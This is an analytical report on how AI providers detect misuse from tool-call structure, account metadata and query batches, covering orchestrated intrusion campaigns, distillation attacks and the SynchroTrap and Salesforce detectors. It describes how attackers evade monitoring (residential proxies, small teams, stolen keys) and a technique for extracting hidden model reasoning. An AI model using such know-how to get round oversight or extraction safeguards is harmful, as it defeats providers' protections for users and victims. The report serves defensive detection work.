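Detection works best on agents with one narrow job. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, built one agent that directs patients to hospital departments and another that files purchase requests. For each they generated 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. Their detector learns the normal order of tool calls and flags traces that break it. If the order is normal, a language model checks whether the contents make sense, for instance whether a patient with foot pain was sent to the ear, nose and throat department.

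In its best configuration, the detector caught 289 of the 300 abnormal hospital traces, with 97 percent precision. The published accuracy implies that the test also included 300 normal traces and that roughly 10 of them set off false alarms, a false-positive rate of about 3 percent. In a separate exercise at a technology company, testers tampered with the workflow of an agent that searches for software vulnerabilities, and Liu and colleagues caught 132 of the 140 altered paths. In one of these, the agent wrote its report before verifying the findings. These results are quite impressive, but a hospital triage agent has a correct order of steps for a detector to learn. A general-purpose agent may have no such order, because it may do bookkeeping in the morning and website repairs in the afternoon.

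Del Rosario (2026), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, tried to cover a wider range of work by training a language model on cybersecurity data and tens of thousands of synthetic agent traces. In a test on 15 malicious and 15 benign traces, the model identified 9 of the malicious ones. It labelled 10 of the benign traces malicious and the other 5 "suspicious".

The model misclassified a routine software release (copy the code, run tests, build, deploy) as privilege escalation, and a workflow that queried a database, made a PDF and emailed it as data exfiltration. Del Rosario estimates that 90 percent of the training data was about attacks, and he blames this for the model treating any series of steps as suspicious. Better training data would presumably help, and thirty traces are too few to establish an error rate. But the email example would be hard for any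 detector based only on which tools were called, because stealing a report and delivering one can take the same three calls.

When Zavrak left out the text of arguments and responses, his detector reached an AUC of 0.90 if the test included tasks from its training data, but only 0.64 on new tasks. It had mostly learned which tools go with which task. The result probably understates how useful the structure of tool calls is for detection, because the attacks in his main dataset mainly altered the tools' inputs and outputs rather than which tools were called.

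A monitor on the machine where the agent runs can do better. *AgentSpy* (2026) records the system calls and network traffic of every process an agent starts and summarises each run as a graph of commands, files and hosts. These graphs distinguished different tasks in 92.2 percent of comparisons, and a related security check flagged four of five attack categories without false alerts. A provider lacks this data when the tools run on the customer's computers.

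Broken agents also produce odd graphs. *MAADBench* (2026), which studies faults in multi-agent systems, found that a mistake in an early step often led to failures in later ones. A provider looking for strange sequences would find many of these failures.

### 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied the largest published sample of real offenders, 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched the summaries to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, which gave 13,873 observations. They then scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding ratings of the actor's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage.

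An account's risk score correlated only weakly with the number of techniques it used (r = 0.27) and with the actor's technical skill (r = 0.28, after the researchers removed skill as a component of the score). Each factor accounts for only 7 or 8 percent of the variation in risk. The median account used 16 techniques. Eighty percent of the accounts used Claude Code, and the choice between chat, API and coding tool made no significant difference to risk.

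The tasks an account used the model for were more informative. Only 54 accounts used it for lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to others), and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Lateral movement is a useful marker for an investigator, but this finding came from summaries of what the accounts had done rather than from the structure of their tool calls.

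GTG-1002, the group behind the September 2025 intrusions, received the maximum score of 100, although its 30 techniques were comparable to those of dozens of medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to orchestration, in which the group's software let the model chain the stages of an attack and act on the results itself. Anthropic's summary of the study also calls the software that attackers build around a model the "more durable differentiator" between higher-risk actors and the rest.

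The study did not measure depth, fan-out or transition probabilities, although its findings seem to favour call graphs because they record orchestration. It identified orchestration by describing its most extreme case, and nobody can calculate from that description how well a structural feature would separate even the worst offenders from the minor ones.

Every account in the sample was banned, so the study cannot yield a false-positive rate for any feature, and its correlations describe only how risk varies among offenders, not how offenders differ from legitimate customers. The figure for Claude Code illustrates the problem, because the study does not give the percentage of legitimate accounts that also used it. If 40 percent did, its use would double the odds that an account was malicious, say from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000. If 80 percent did, its use would not change the odds.

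The sample is also skewed towards activity that Anthropic already knew how to find. Its automated safeguards and investigators had caught all of the accounts, so an operation that looked ordinary enough to escape notice could not appear in the data. The researchers then kept only the accounts with enough detail to match to ATT&CK.

### GTG-10007 and the decompiler

Anthropic's September 2026 collection gives the clearest description of an orchestrated operation as a stream of tool calls. A group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations. Anthropic calls the group GTG-10007. A lead agent divided the reconnaissance and the work inside compromised networks among many sub-agents running in parallel. The group saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, so each new session could resume where the last had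 stopped. Another thirteen agents collected material from websites on a schedule.

The group also looked for unknown flaws in security products. Its agents loaded a product's software into a decompiler, a tool that turns a finished program back into something like source code. They analysed it over thousands of tool calls, mostly in long runs of consecutive calls to the decompiler. The agents then proposed possible flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested it on copies of the product and revised it until it worked. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month.

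In graph terms, the lead agent had a high fan-out, and each decompiler call was very likely to be followed by another. Both features are easy to compute from tool names. If a model's training data covered only ordinary coding, it might contain no decompiler calls, and the model would then assign such a call zero probability and infinite surprise. In practice, engineers reserve a small probability for unseen events, which would make the surprise score finite but still very high.

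Security companies also decompile software, to analyse malware or to find flaws before criminals do. A baseline built from their sessions would make the same stream of calls unsurprising. If one decompiler call is followed by another 95 percent of the time, each repetition has a surprisal of only 0.07 bits. Anthropic does not say that the long runs of calls led it to the group, and it gives no comparable figures for legitimate researchers.

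The opposite error is just as easy to make. A Russian espionage group in the same collection, GTG-20006, had agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if they did, modify it, rebuild it and check again until the detection stopped. The tool sequence could be run, edit, run, edit, which is also how a programmer fixes a failing test. The invented coding model above would score this sequence at 1 bit per transition, less surprising than the average legitimate session.

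### Recognising machine-written prompts

Scripts usually write prompts by filling in a template, so these prompts are more uniform than the ones people type. Anthropic found influence operations that reused instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions and ran software that called Claude in fixed batches. One of them, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency, published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites. Its prompts all specified the same JSON structure (a standard format for data), exact character limits and three or four internal links per article.

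| Sign | What a provider needs | Where it also occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Identical opening text | Cache hits (metadata) | Any product with standing instructions |
| One template with changing details | Hashes of passages, or similarity scores (content-derived) | Invoices, support tickets, product descriptions |
| Nearly constant length | Token counts (metadata) | Scheduled and batch jobs |
| Output of one session returns as input to another | Hashes or a comparison of the texts (content-derived) | Lead agents and their sub-agents |
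| Few human turns | Message roles and timing (metadata) | Coding agents |

Length is the easiest of these to check. Suppose a script fills a 900-token template with a name and address of 5 to 25 tokens. The prompts will then be 905 to 925 tokens long, and the standard deviation of their lengths will be under 1 percent of the mean. People rarely write prompts of such uniform length. The uniformity disappears if the script inserts whole documents of different sizes, and the check only works on the first request of a session, because later requests include the growing conversation history.

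Template reuse is harder to establish without the text. A script that puts the changing details first would avoid a cache hit, and changing a single name gives the whole prompt a different hash. The provider would have to hash many short passages and count the matches between two prompts, or compute a similarity score. The French agency's fixed output format would count as metadata only if the agency had specified it through the API's separate schema setting. Anthropic's account suggests that the agency described the format in the prompt, in which case a program would have to read the prompt to find it.

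The most direct sign of a pipeline is that one session's output reappears as another's input, but detecting this also requires examining content. Zavrak's rule for linking tool calls within a session is a similar check. It links two calls if the later call's arguments contain the first 50 characters of the earlier call's response, or any of the response's first five words that is longer than four characters. It skips responses of more than 1,000 characters to avoid chance matches. A provider using a similar rule across sessions would have to compare a huge number of texts, and would miss any output that the pipeline had paraphrased between sessions.

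Message roles alone are an unreliable way to count human turns, because the "user" role covers both text a person typed and text a script sent. The provider has to combine roles with timing to guess which it was.

All five signs are good evidence of automation, but legitimate automation also produces all of them. An online shop that has a model write 9,000 product descriptions would use a template, a fixed format and exact character limits, as the French agency did. The agency's offence was passing off 70 sites as independent newsrooms, and investigators connected the sites through their shared hosting. In two of the influence cases, an advertising or marketing firm ran the operation alongside its ordinary commercial business, so the honest and dishonest prompts could come from the same company.

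Anthropic uses signs of this general type. After banning the operator of a Russian propaganda network in the Central African Republic, it built automated detections from the network's "behavioral signatures". It does not specify what these signatures are, whether they include features of the text, or how often they flag an innocent customer. Outside investigators provided the original lead.

### Do penetration testers and attackers differ in structure?

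A penetration tester breaks into a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. Testers and criminals try to get through the same defences, so their work is likely to look similar, and in the field cases it does. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking extortion group, kept a scope file for each target. It ran parallel agents for reconnaissance and exploitation, retested their findings and merged the confirmed ones into a report. A professional testing firm could use the same workflow unchanged. The group also used an open-source penetration testing platform, and Anthropic says both the group and a hacktivist used PentAGI, a free attack framework.

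*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which tested ways to find unapproved AI agents on company computers, reports that structural rules could not separate an agent from a harmless program that behaved like one. A tester and a thief may be harder to tell apart, because they can use the same kind of software, whereas the two programs in that experiment were different kinds.

Attackers and legitimate testers probably still differ in some ways, such as how many organisations they target. GTG-50020 attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, repeating one successful method with slight changes. Few testers would run the same test for thirty clients in one week. The attacks would appear as a repeated subsequence of tool calls, but so would a tester's scan of thirty machines at one client. To distinguish the two, the provider has to know who owns the targets, and the targets' addresses are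 in the tool-call arguments. The provider could store hashes of the domain names and count them, but this feature is still derived from content. A researcher who checks many companies for one newly published flaw would also have a high count.

Activity after a successful break-in may be more revealing. A tester needs only enough data to show that the break-in worked, while a thief wants all of it, so theft should produce more data-gathering calls and more input tokens. This doesn't hold if the thief has an agent write one command that copies a database straight to another server, because the data then never reaches the model. Affiliates of the extortion collective ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte from one technology provider. At four bytes per token, that would be some 250 billion tokens, over four times the input of all 4,265 coding sessions in TraceLab, so much of it is very unlikely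 to have passed through a model.

Neither of these differences has a published error rate in the field cases, and both are weaker evidence than the target's permission, which is what separates the two groups. Permission is a matter of contracts and can't be determined from the structure of tool calls or sub-agent trees. Anthropic therefore routes riskier security work that could serve either attack or defence through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets defensive practitioners continue to use its models for that work.

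Knowing who the customer is does not fully settle whether the use is malicious either. Companies pay bug bounties to outsiders who report flaws, and one ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies it had broken into and extorted.

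## Linking accounts run by one operator

Request timing and call graphs describe one account at a time, and an operator with thousands of accounts can keep each one looking normal. The best-documented cases are campaigns to copy AI models by distillation (training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers). AI companies routinely distil their own models, but the providers say that in the campaigns below, outsiders collected the answers without permission.

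The first four rows use figures from Anthropic's September 2026 collection of misuse cases. The last row, on a campaign against OpenAI, uses figures from Johnson (2026), *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | more than 3,500 | nearly 3 million | under 860 |
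| Zhipu, ten days | 273 | 770,609 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | more than 1,500 | more than 400,000 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | under 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI, two days | 4,000 | 16,000 | 2 |

For comparison, a single coding session in the GitHub Copilot sample averaged more than 50 model calls. Some accounts may have been much busier than the averages in the table, and Zhipu rotated through its pool, so each account was probably busier while in use. But a per-account volume limit low enough to flag two prompts a day would flag nearly every user.

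### Building the graph

To find such groups, a provider can draw a graph that links two accounts whenever they share something, such as a payment card, network address, device or pattern of activity. A link is stronger evidence of a common operator if few other accounts share the same detail. A simple weight for each link is log₂(N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that have the detail. This is the same measure of surprise used for tool calls in a Markov model, because n/N is the probability that a randomly chosen account has the detail.

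Suppose a provider has a million accounts. A payment card that appears on four of them has a weight of 17.9 bits, a network address with 500 accounts behind it has 11.0 bits, and an email domain with 250,000 users has 2 bits. Two accounts with the same card and address score 28.9 bits. Two with the same address and email domain score 13 bits, which is weak evidence because about 125 of the 499 other accounts at that address would have the same domain by chance. A cutoff of 20 bits would link only the first pair.

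Adding the weights assumes that the details are independent, but they often aren't. Ten employees of one company may share a payment card, an office address and working hours, all because they have the same employer. Adding the weights therefore overstates the evidence for a link, especially for ordinary business customers. Even a correct link shows only that the accounts have the same operator, so the provider needs other evidence that the operator is doing harm.

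The simplest way to turn edges into clusters is to group all accounts connected by a chain of edges. This is fast, but it can group unrelated accounts. If A shares a card with B, and B shares a device with C, then A and C end up in the same cluster even if they have nothing in common. A single bad edge can merge two large groups, which is a good reason to give very low weights to edges based on public Wi-Fi, VPNs and cloud hosts.

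### SynchroTrap

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, the classic large-scale example from Facebook. The system looks for accounts that repeatedly do the same thing at about the same time. The researchers suggest that attackers' accounts act in sync for economic reasons, because attackers have a limited number of machines and the customers who buy fake likes or followers set deadlines.

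SynchroTrap compares only actions of the same type, such as logins with logins. It reduces each action to an account, a time and a "constraint object", which is something the attacker cannot easily vary. For logins and photo uploads, this object is the IP address. For likes, follows and app installations, it is the page, person or app targeted. Two actions by different accounts match if they have the same object and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour.

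For each pair of accounts, SynchroTrap computes the Jaccard similarity, |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B| − |A ∩ B|), where A and B are the two accounts' sets of actions and A ∩ B contains the matches. If one account logs in from an address 10 times in a week, another does so 12 times and 8 of the logins match, the similarity is 8/(10 + 12 − 8), or 0.57. SynchroTrap keeps the pairs above a threshold, which Facebook did not disclose, and groups accounts connected by a chain of these pairs. It relies on repeated matches rather than on the rarity of the addresses.

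Comparing every pair among a million accounts would take about 500 billion comparisons. SynchroTrap avoids most of this work by comparing only accounts that share an object and by storing daily counts to add up at the end of the week. On a cluster of 200 machines, the daily jobs took a few hours and the weekly ones took up to about 15 hours.

The last step is to discard small clusters. Facebook's security team set the minimum at 200 accounts, because in its experience almost all the accounts in larger clusters were malicious.

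In August 2013, SynchroTrap detected 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff checked random samples by hand and confirmed 99.0 percent of the accounts flagged for page likes, 99.7 percent of those flagged for Instagram follows and every sampled account in the other three categories. If the samples were representative, roughly 9,000 of the flagged accounts were innocent, which is a low false-positive rate for a network with more than 600 million daily users. Facebook's existing defences had missed between 76 and 98 percent of the flagged accounts in the three categories where Cao and colleagues could make the comparison. The detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many malicious accounts escaped all of the systems.

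The paper also gives a much less impressive mathematical guarantee. Cao and colleagues prove that, however many accounts the attacker owns, only a limited number can act on one object without matching each other too often. The limit is the number of ways to choose w/2 items from w, where w is the number of time windows in the detection period. In their example of one-hour windows over one week, w is 168 and the limit is about 10⁴⁹ accounts. The true limit is lower because the proof uses a loose condition, but they do not calculate it.

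An AI provider could reuse the method for shared addresses, but it would lose the other kind of constraint object, the target of an action. Likes and follows have a visible target. On an AI service, millions of accounts call the same few models, and the target of an intrusion appears only in the arguments of tool calls.

Scheduled software would also cause false matches. Two unrelated companies that run hourly jobs from the same cloud host would have a similarity of 1, the highest possible score. People rarely upload photos every hour for a week, but recurring jobs are a large part of normal traffic on agent platforms. A provider would need to use a much shorter window or look for irregular coincidences, such as twenty accounts that all stop at 3:17 and restart at 3:52.

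Security companies now sell related tools. Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) announces a dashboard that tracks activity over time under hashed user IDs. Cloudflare says fraudsters increasingly use AI to get past checks that consider each request separately. Because Cloudflare is describing its own product, this is weaker evidence than Facebook's hand-checked samples.

### What linking found in the distillation campaigns

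Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

The DeepSeek campaign was the smallest, but it is the clearest example of linking. Its accounts shared payment methods and had identical patterns and coordinated timing. Anthropic took this as a sign of load balancing, in which an operator spreads requests across accounts to get more work done, survive failures and avoid detection. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made them harder to recognise as one operation.

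Anthropic used metadata mainly to identify who was behind the accounts. It relied on IP addresses, infrastructure and "request metadata", and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the Moonshot metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic doesn't list the metadata fields it used, so the term could cover anything from a login email to a label that software attached to each request.

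In MiniMax's case, the timing of the campaign also matched the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A provider can see a shift like this from model names alone. But many honest customers also switch on release day, so the shift is more useful for understanding a known cluster than for finding one.

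The prompts showed what the accounts were for. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights based on real data, which any business might ask. It was suspicious because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times. Other prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer or to grade answers against a rubric, and both tasks produce training material. Request counts would not distinguish this activity from a company working through a large archive. Anthropic says it has built both classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting systems" for such campaigns, but gives no error rates and does not say which kind of signal came first.

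The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges, about nine times as many as these three combined. One pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used residential proxies (which route traffic through home internet connections), disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. Each of these removes a kind of connection between accounts that a linking system would look for. After Anthropic banned this pool, the traffic quickly moved to a second one. A sudden move like that links the two pools, because activity stops in one just as it increases in the other.

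Alibaba's software also linked the requests by inserting the same instruction into every one, telling Claude to write its reasoning between text tags before answering. A provider could detect the repetition by hashing passages, but that still relies on prompt content. Some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a cluster of accounts that looked like one customer was partly a shared proxy service.

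OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a July 2026 attempt to extract "protected reasoning", the model's internal record of how it works through a task. According to Johnson, the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to transcribe it in plain text. The number of suspicious users rose from 4,000 on July 24 and 25 to 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI shut the campaign down.

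These users shared an extraction technique, which is a weaker link than a shared payment card because strangers can learn the same technique. Johnson reports that OpenAI was unsure whether all the activity was related. The company attributed a "core cluster" to people working on Moonshot's behalf but gave no technical evidence. The figure of 15,000 is therefore best read as the number of users who fitted a pattern, and one operator may have controlled only some of them.

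A provider might be able to detect this technique without interpreting any prompts. The provider issues the encrypted reasoning as a string, so a program could check whether that string had returned in the wrong conversation. If it came back from a different account, that would be a very strong link between the two accounts. Anthropic found Moonshot and DeepSeek using a similar method against Claude, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said that it links accounts this way.

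On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), numbered AA26-251A (WaterISAC, *Joint Advisory*, 2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). The agencies recommend that providers watch the ratio of usage to subscriptions, new accounts that immediately run at their maximum, and throughput on the scale of a large enterprise.

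All three checks use metadata and would flag some honest customers. For example, a company that moves a finished product over from a competing model would run at full volume on its first day. The usage ratio is more specific because it targets a reported practice. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. A subscription that five people share should show more activity, over more hours of the day, than one person could produce by hand, but so should a subscription that one person uses to run five agents.

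The agencies also want model providers, cloud platforms and API aggregators to compare their records, since the Chinese companies spread their requests among them, leaving each with only part of the graph of linked accounts. TechInformed cites Google's disclosure of a similar campaign against its Gemini models, which used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract reasoning.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. This would be a big improvement, but it is not a detection rate, because making each stolen answer less useful can reduce the harvest without identifying any more accounts. The estimate also has to account for campaigns that Anthropic has not noticed.

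### Why a small team is harder to find

A company that wants millions of answers needs many accounts or a few extremely busy ones, while a team breaking into thirty organisations may need only a handful. Two hundred accounts acting together give a detector 19,900 matching pairs, but five accounts give it only ten. Groups of five are also common among honest customers, because any small company or university lab can form one. SynchroTrap would discard groups that small, and even Zhipu's pool of 273 would only just pass its minimum group size.

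Intrusions can also finish before a clustering job starts. In one case that Anthropic links to suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. SynchroTrap's weekly comparison would not have found anything until days later.

Linking works better against a small team if the provider already knows one of its accounts. Searching a million accounts for any suspicious pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, so even very rare coincidences will turn up many times. Comparing every account with one banned account takes only a million, which reduces the expected number of chance matches by a factor of about 500,000. One shared card or unusual proxy may then be enough to justify an investigation, as when Anthropic connected the poxvirus reseller to an account farm it had already banned. The provider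 still has to find the first account another way, such as through a content classifier or a victim's report.

Linking accounts can remove a harmful operation before anyone has recognised the harm. The studio behind the deceptive dating apps got most of its access through Chinese proxy networks, and Anthropic says its general measures against account abuse often disrupt accounts of this kind. The studio's prompts looked innocent, but its accounts had connections that an ordinary companion app would not need. An intrusion team would also risk losing its accounts if it bought access from the same resellers, but not if it paid with its own card and that card had no links to known abuse.

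### Several actors behind one account

The opposite problem arises when an account has more than one user and only some of them are malicious, as can happen when API keys are stolen. David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, cites findings from Google's threat intelligence group that some victims incurred over $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and that some reached $1 million before the access was cut off. Criminals also resell stolen access. Google suspects that one service, which charges roughly $60 a month for unlimited use, runs on stolen keys.

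Theft on this scale should be easy to see in an account's spending, but an intruder who needs fewer requests is much harder to notice. According to Anthropic, one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a single stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

Intruders are hardest to spot on the accounts with the most traffic. An intruder who sends 2,000 requests a day makes the daily total five times as large on an account that normally sends 500, but only 1 percent larger on one that normally sends 200,000. That increase is probably smaller than the normal variation from one day to the next.

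A provider can reduce this problem by splitting an account's requests into streams according to API key, network origin, software and any user identifiers the customer supplies, then comparing each stream with the account's history. A new stream that comes from an unfamiliar hosting company, runs at different hours and calls tools the customer has never used will stand out far more than it would in the account's combined traffic. Legitimate requests from a new overseas office will also stand out in the first week. If the intruder sends requests through the victim's own servers, the network origin will not change.

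Hijacked accounts also distort the graph, because a stolen key can connect an innocent company to the thief's other accounts. This was a common problem for SynchroTrap. When Facebook's reviewers examined accounts from the app-installation campaigns, they classed 28.6 percent as fake. Attackers had taken over another 64.3 percent through malware or social engineering, so most of the accounts had a legitimate owner. Cao and colleagues therefore cancelled a flagged account's actions only when they matched those of the other accounts in its cluster.

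Proxy resellers spread each customer's requests over many accounts and mix many customers' requests in each account. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts simultaneously and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. A system that linked all of these accounts would correctly identify the reseller, but it would not find an intruder among the reseller's customers, because the intruder's requests might be scattered over dozens of accounts. Grouping the requests by customer would probably require content, such as standing instructions that recur across accounts.

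Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious proxy activity to a particular organisation instead of banning accounts one by one. Even then, the provider may not know whose behaviour it is observing. Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers, while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. DeepSeek did much the same. The requests had the timing and tool calls of ordinary use because they came from ordinary users. The evidence of fraud was in the accounts used to send them, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

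Honest businesses also put many unrelated people behind one account. Developers in the United States and Europe commonly use routing services that pass each request to whichever model suits the job. The NSA, CISA and FBI warn that some aggregators automatically obscure their users' metadata. A mixture of languages, working hours and tools is normal in an account held by such a service.

Sometimes a provider has no harvesting accounts to link. Anthropic found that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Third-party apps and routing services had logged and sold the conversations, so the requests came from ordinary Claude users.

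## How detectors perform with and without content

In the cases described so far, providers reported what they found but rarely how often their methods work. Researchers have tested a number of detectors on labelled examples. Some use only encrypted packets, and others use a model's internal state. Their error rates are hard to compare because one detector may classify a single request while another classifies a session, a batch of queries or a week of traffic.

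### What encrypted traffic gives away

Research on eavesdropping provides the purest tests of metadata. A chatbot usually streams its answer, sending each piece as soon as the model has written it. Encryption hides the words but not the size or timing of each packet. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack, developed at Microsoft, that infers the topic of a user's prompt from the sequence of packet sizes and the gaps between packets. Earlier researchers had used packet sizes to work out the length of each token. The newer attack also works when providers send tokens in groups, which hides those lengths.

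*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) applies the same idea to agents. Its attack, AgentPrint, uses traffic patterns to infer which agent a person is using, so an eavesdropper might learn that someone is consulting a medical agent. In one version of the task, the eavesdropper picks from a fixed list of agents, which is easier than recognising one among all existing agents.

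A provider has better data than an eavesdropper, including exact token counts and tool names, so it could presumably infer topics at least as well without reading any content. This would help it find the accounts that do security work, but would help much less with finding the criminals among them, since legitimate testers work on the same topics. These attacks also suggest that a promise not to read prompts protects customers less than it appears to.

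### Salesforce's detector

Salesforce, a business software company, uses a behavioural detector on Agentforce, a platform where customers build their own agents. Matt Rittinghouse and Millie Huang of Salesforce described it at a security conference in March 2026. According to *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a written summary of their talk, the platform handles about 1.8 million prompts a day from more than 12,000 active agents in 55,000 organisations. Salesforce treats the prompts as customer data that its security team cannot inspect, so the detector works from records of what the agents did.

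The detector compares each session with the past behaviour of the user, the agent and the organisation. It measures how often the agent queried the database and what share of the available data it read. It also checks whether the agent touched fields that agents rarely use or that Salesforce has marked as personal data. The score is how many standard deviations the session is from normal. If an agent usually reads 200 records per session with a standard deviation of 50, a session that reads 500 is six standard deviations above normal.

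The agent's baseline was the most useful addition, because an agent built for one job is more predictable than a person. Comparing an agent with its own past behaviour in the same organisation produced far fewer false alarms than comparing users with theirs. A new agent has no past behaviour to compare against, so Salesforce expects noisy results for about the agent's first 14 days.

Simple counts of agent calls and of access to sensitive data worked better than the team's score for the complexity of database queries. The team had expected thieves to write elaborate queries, but the score failed because the agents write the queries, so complexity mostly reflected how a customer had designed its agent. Combining several tables of metadata to give each query more context also failed. It was so slow that the team went back to a single table, which cut retraining time to a third.

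Salesforce's detector produces fewer than 30 alerts a day, about one per 60,000 prompts. A security team can handle that many, but the number does not show that the detector is accurate. The speakers recommended adjusting a detector until it produces as many alerts as the team wants, and a detector that picked sessions at random could also produce 30 a day. Salesforce has published neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate, and at the time of the talk it was still working out how to grade past alerts. The pilot ran in batches with a delay of 12 to 24 hours, far longer than the break-in in Anthropic's GTG-1002 example took.

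Salesforce also has an advantage over most model providers because it runs the database. It can tell from metadata which fields an agent read, without looking at the conversation. When a customer's agent queries the customer's own database, a model provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI can find the same facts only in the arguments and results of tool calls, which would count as content.

### Borrowing from fraud detection

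Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns*, tried to measure how much the pattern of a session helps detection beyond the text of a prompt. They borrowed from payment fraud detection, where a new device or a sudden burst of spending raises a customer's risk score. Their detector updates its score at every turn, before the agent takes its next action and in time to stop it.

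The researchers generated 12,000 sessions from templates, and half of the test sessions were attacks. The attacks followed four patterns. In one, the agent reads a sensitive file and then emails it to an outsider, and in another, it moves step by step from low-risk tools to high-risk ones. The detector computes 42 features and feeds them to XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees.

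Each of the detector's decisions covers a session up to a given turn. The detector flagged 66 percent of the partial sessions that led to an attack, with 90 percent precision. Yu and colleagues do not give a false-positive rate, but if half of the partial sessions belonged to attacks, the rate would be about 7 percent. The detector stopped 92 percent of the attacks before they did damage, which is higher than 66 percent because it had several chances to flag each session.

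A classifier that read only the current prompt and any attached outside text flagged 15 percent of the partial attacks, and one that read the last three turns flagged 55 percent. Much of the improvement therefore came from looking at more than one turn, which a detector can do whether or not it reads the text. The fraud-style detector was also about nine times faster, taking 4.6 milliseconds per decision.

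The researchers then trained the detector on one group of features at a time. They scored each version by F1, which combines precision and detection rate into a number from 0 to 1.

| Features used | F1 |
|---|---|
| Tool the agent is about to use | 0.00 |
| Surrounding content, such as retrieved documents | 0.27 |
| Current prompt | 0.57 |
| Session history | 0.74 |
| Fraud-style patterns | 0.76 |
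| All five groups | 0.81 |

The feature groups do not separate behaviour from content, so the comparison does not establish behaviour's apparent advantage. The fraud-style group includes flags for new email recipients and new file paths, which come from the arguments of tool calls. The session group includes a measure of how far the conversation's meaning has drifted. The sessions had no timestamps, so the experiment could not test request timing.

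The fraud-style features also match the attacks suspiciously well. One of them counts the turns between the first sensitive read and a later message to an outsider, which nearly defines the first attack pattern. The result shows that a detector can learn four patterns its designers already had in mind. It would be much more convincing if someone else had written the attacks. Yu and colleagues were also mainly trying to protect agents from manipulation, whereas a provider looking for intruders has to catch customers whose agents are doing what they were told.

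### Testing batches of queries

A detector can also read the text of queries but judge them as a batch. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, used this approach to detect model extraction, the kind of copying seen in the distillation campaigns. Their detector ignores accounts, timestamps and traffic volume. It converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares a window of 1,500 queries with past queries from legitimate users.

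The comparison uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its square is the average similarity between queries in the new window, plus the average similarity between queries in the reference set, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets. If these averages are 0.34, 0.30 and 0.28, the squared MMD is 0.34 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.08. If the two sets came from the same source, all three averages would be about equal and the squared MMD would be close to zero. The researchers set the alarm threshold by comparing legitimate batches with each other, so they needed no examples of attacks.

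In tests on 14 pairings of published extraction methods with ordinary queries, the detector flagged 0.3 percent of legitimate windows and every window that consisted entirely of attack queries. It caught 93.7 percent of windows in which 10 percent of the queries were attacks, and 59.0 percent when 5 percent were.

Detection declines as attack queries make up less of the window because the squared MMD is proportional to the square of their share. At 5 percent, the signal is 1/400 as strong as in a window of only attack queries. A larger window helps because it reduces the random noise around that signal. On five of the pairings, with attack queries at 5 percent, the detector caught 1.2 percent of 100-query windows and 74.4 percent of 1,500-query windows.

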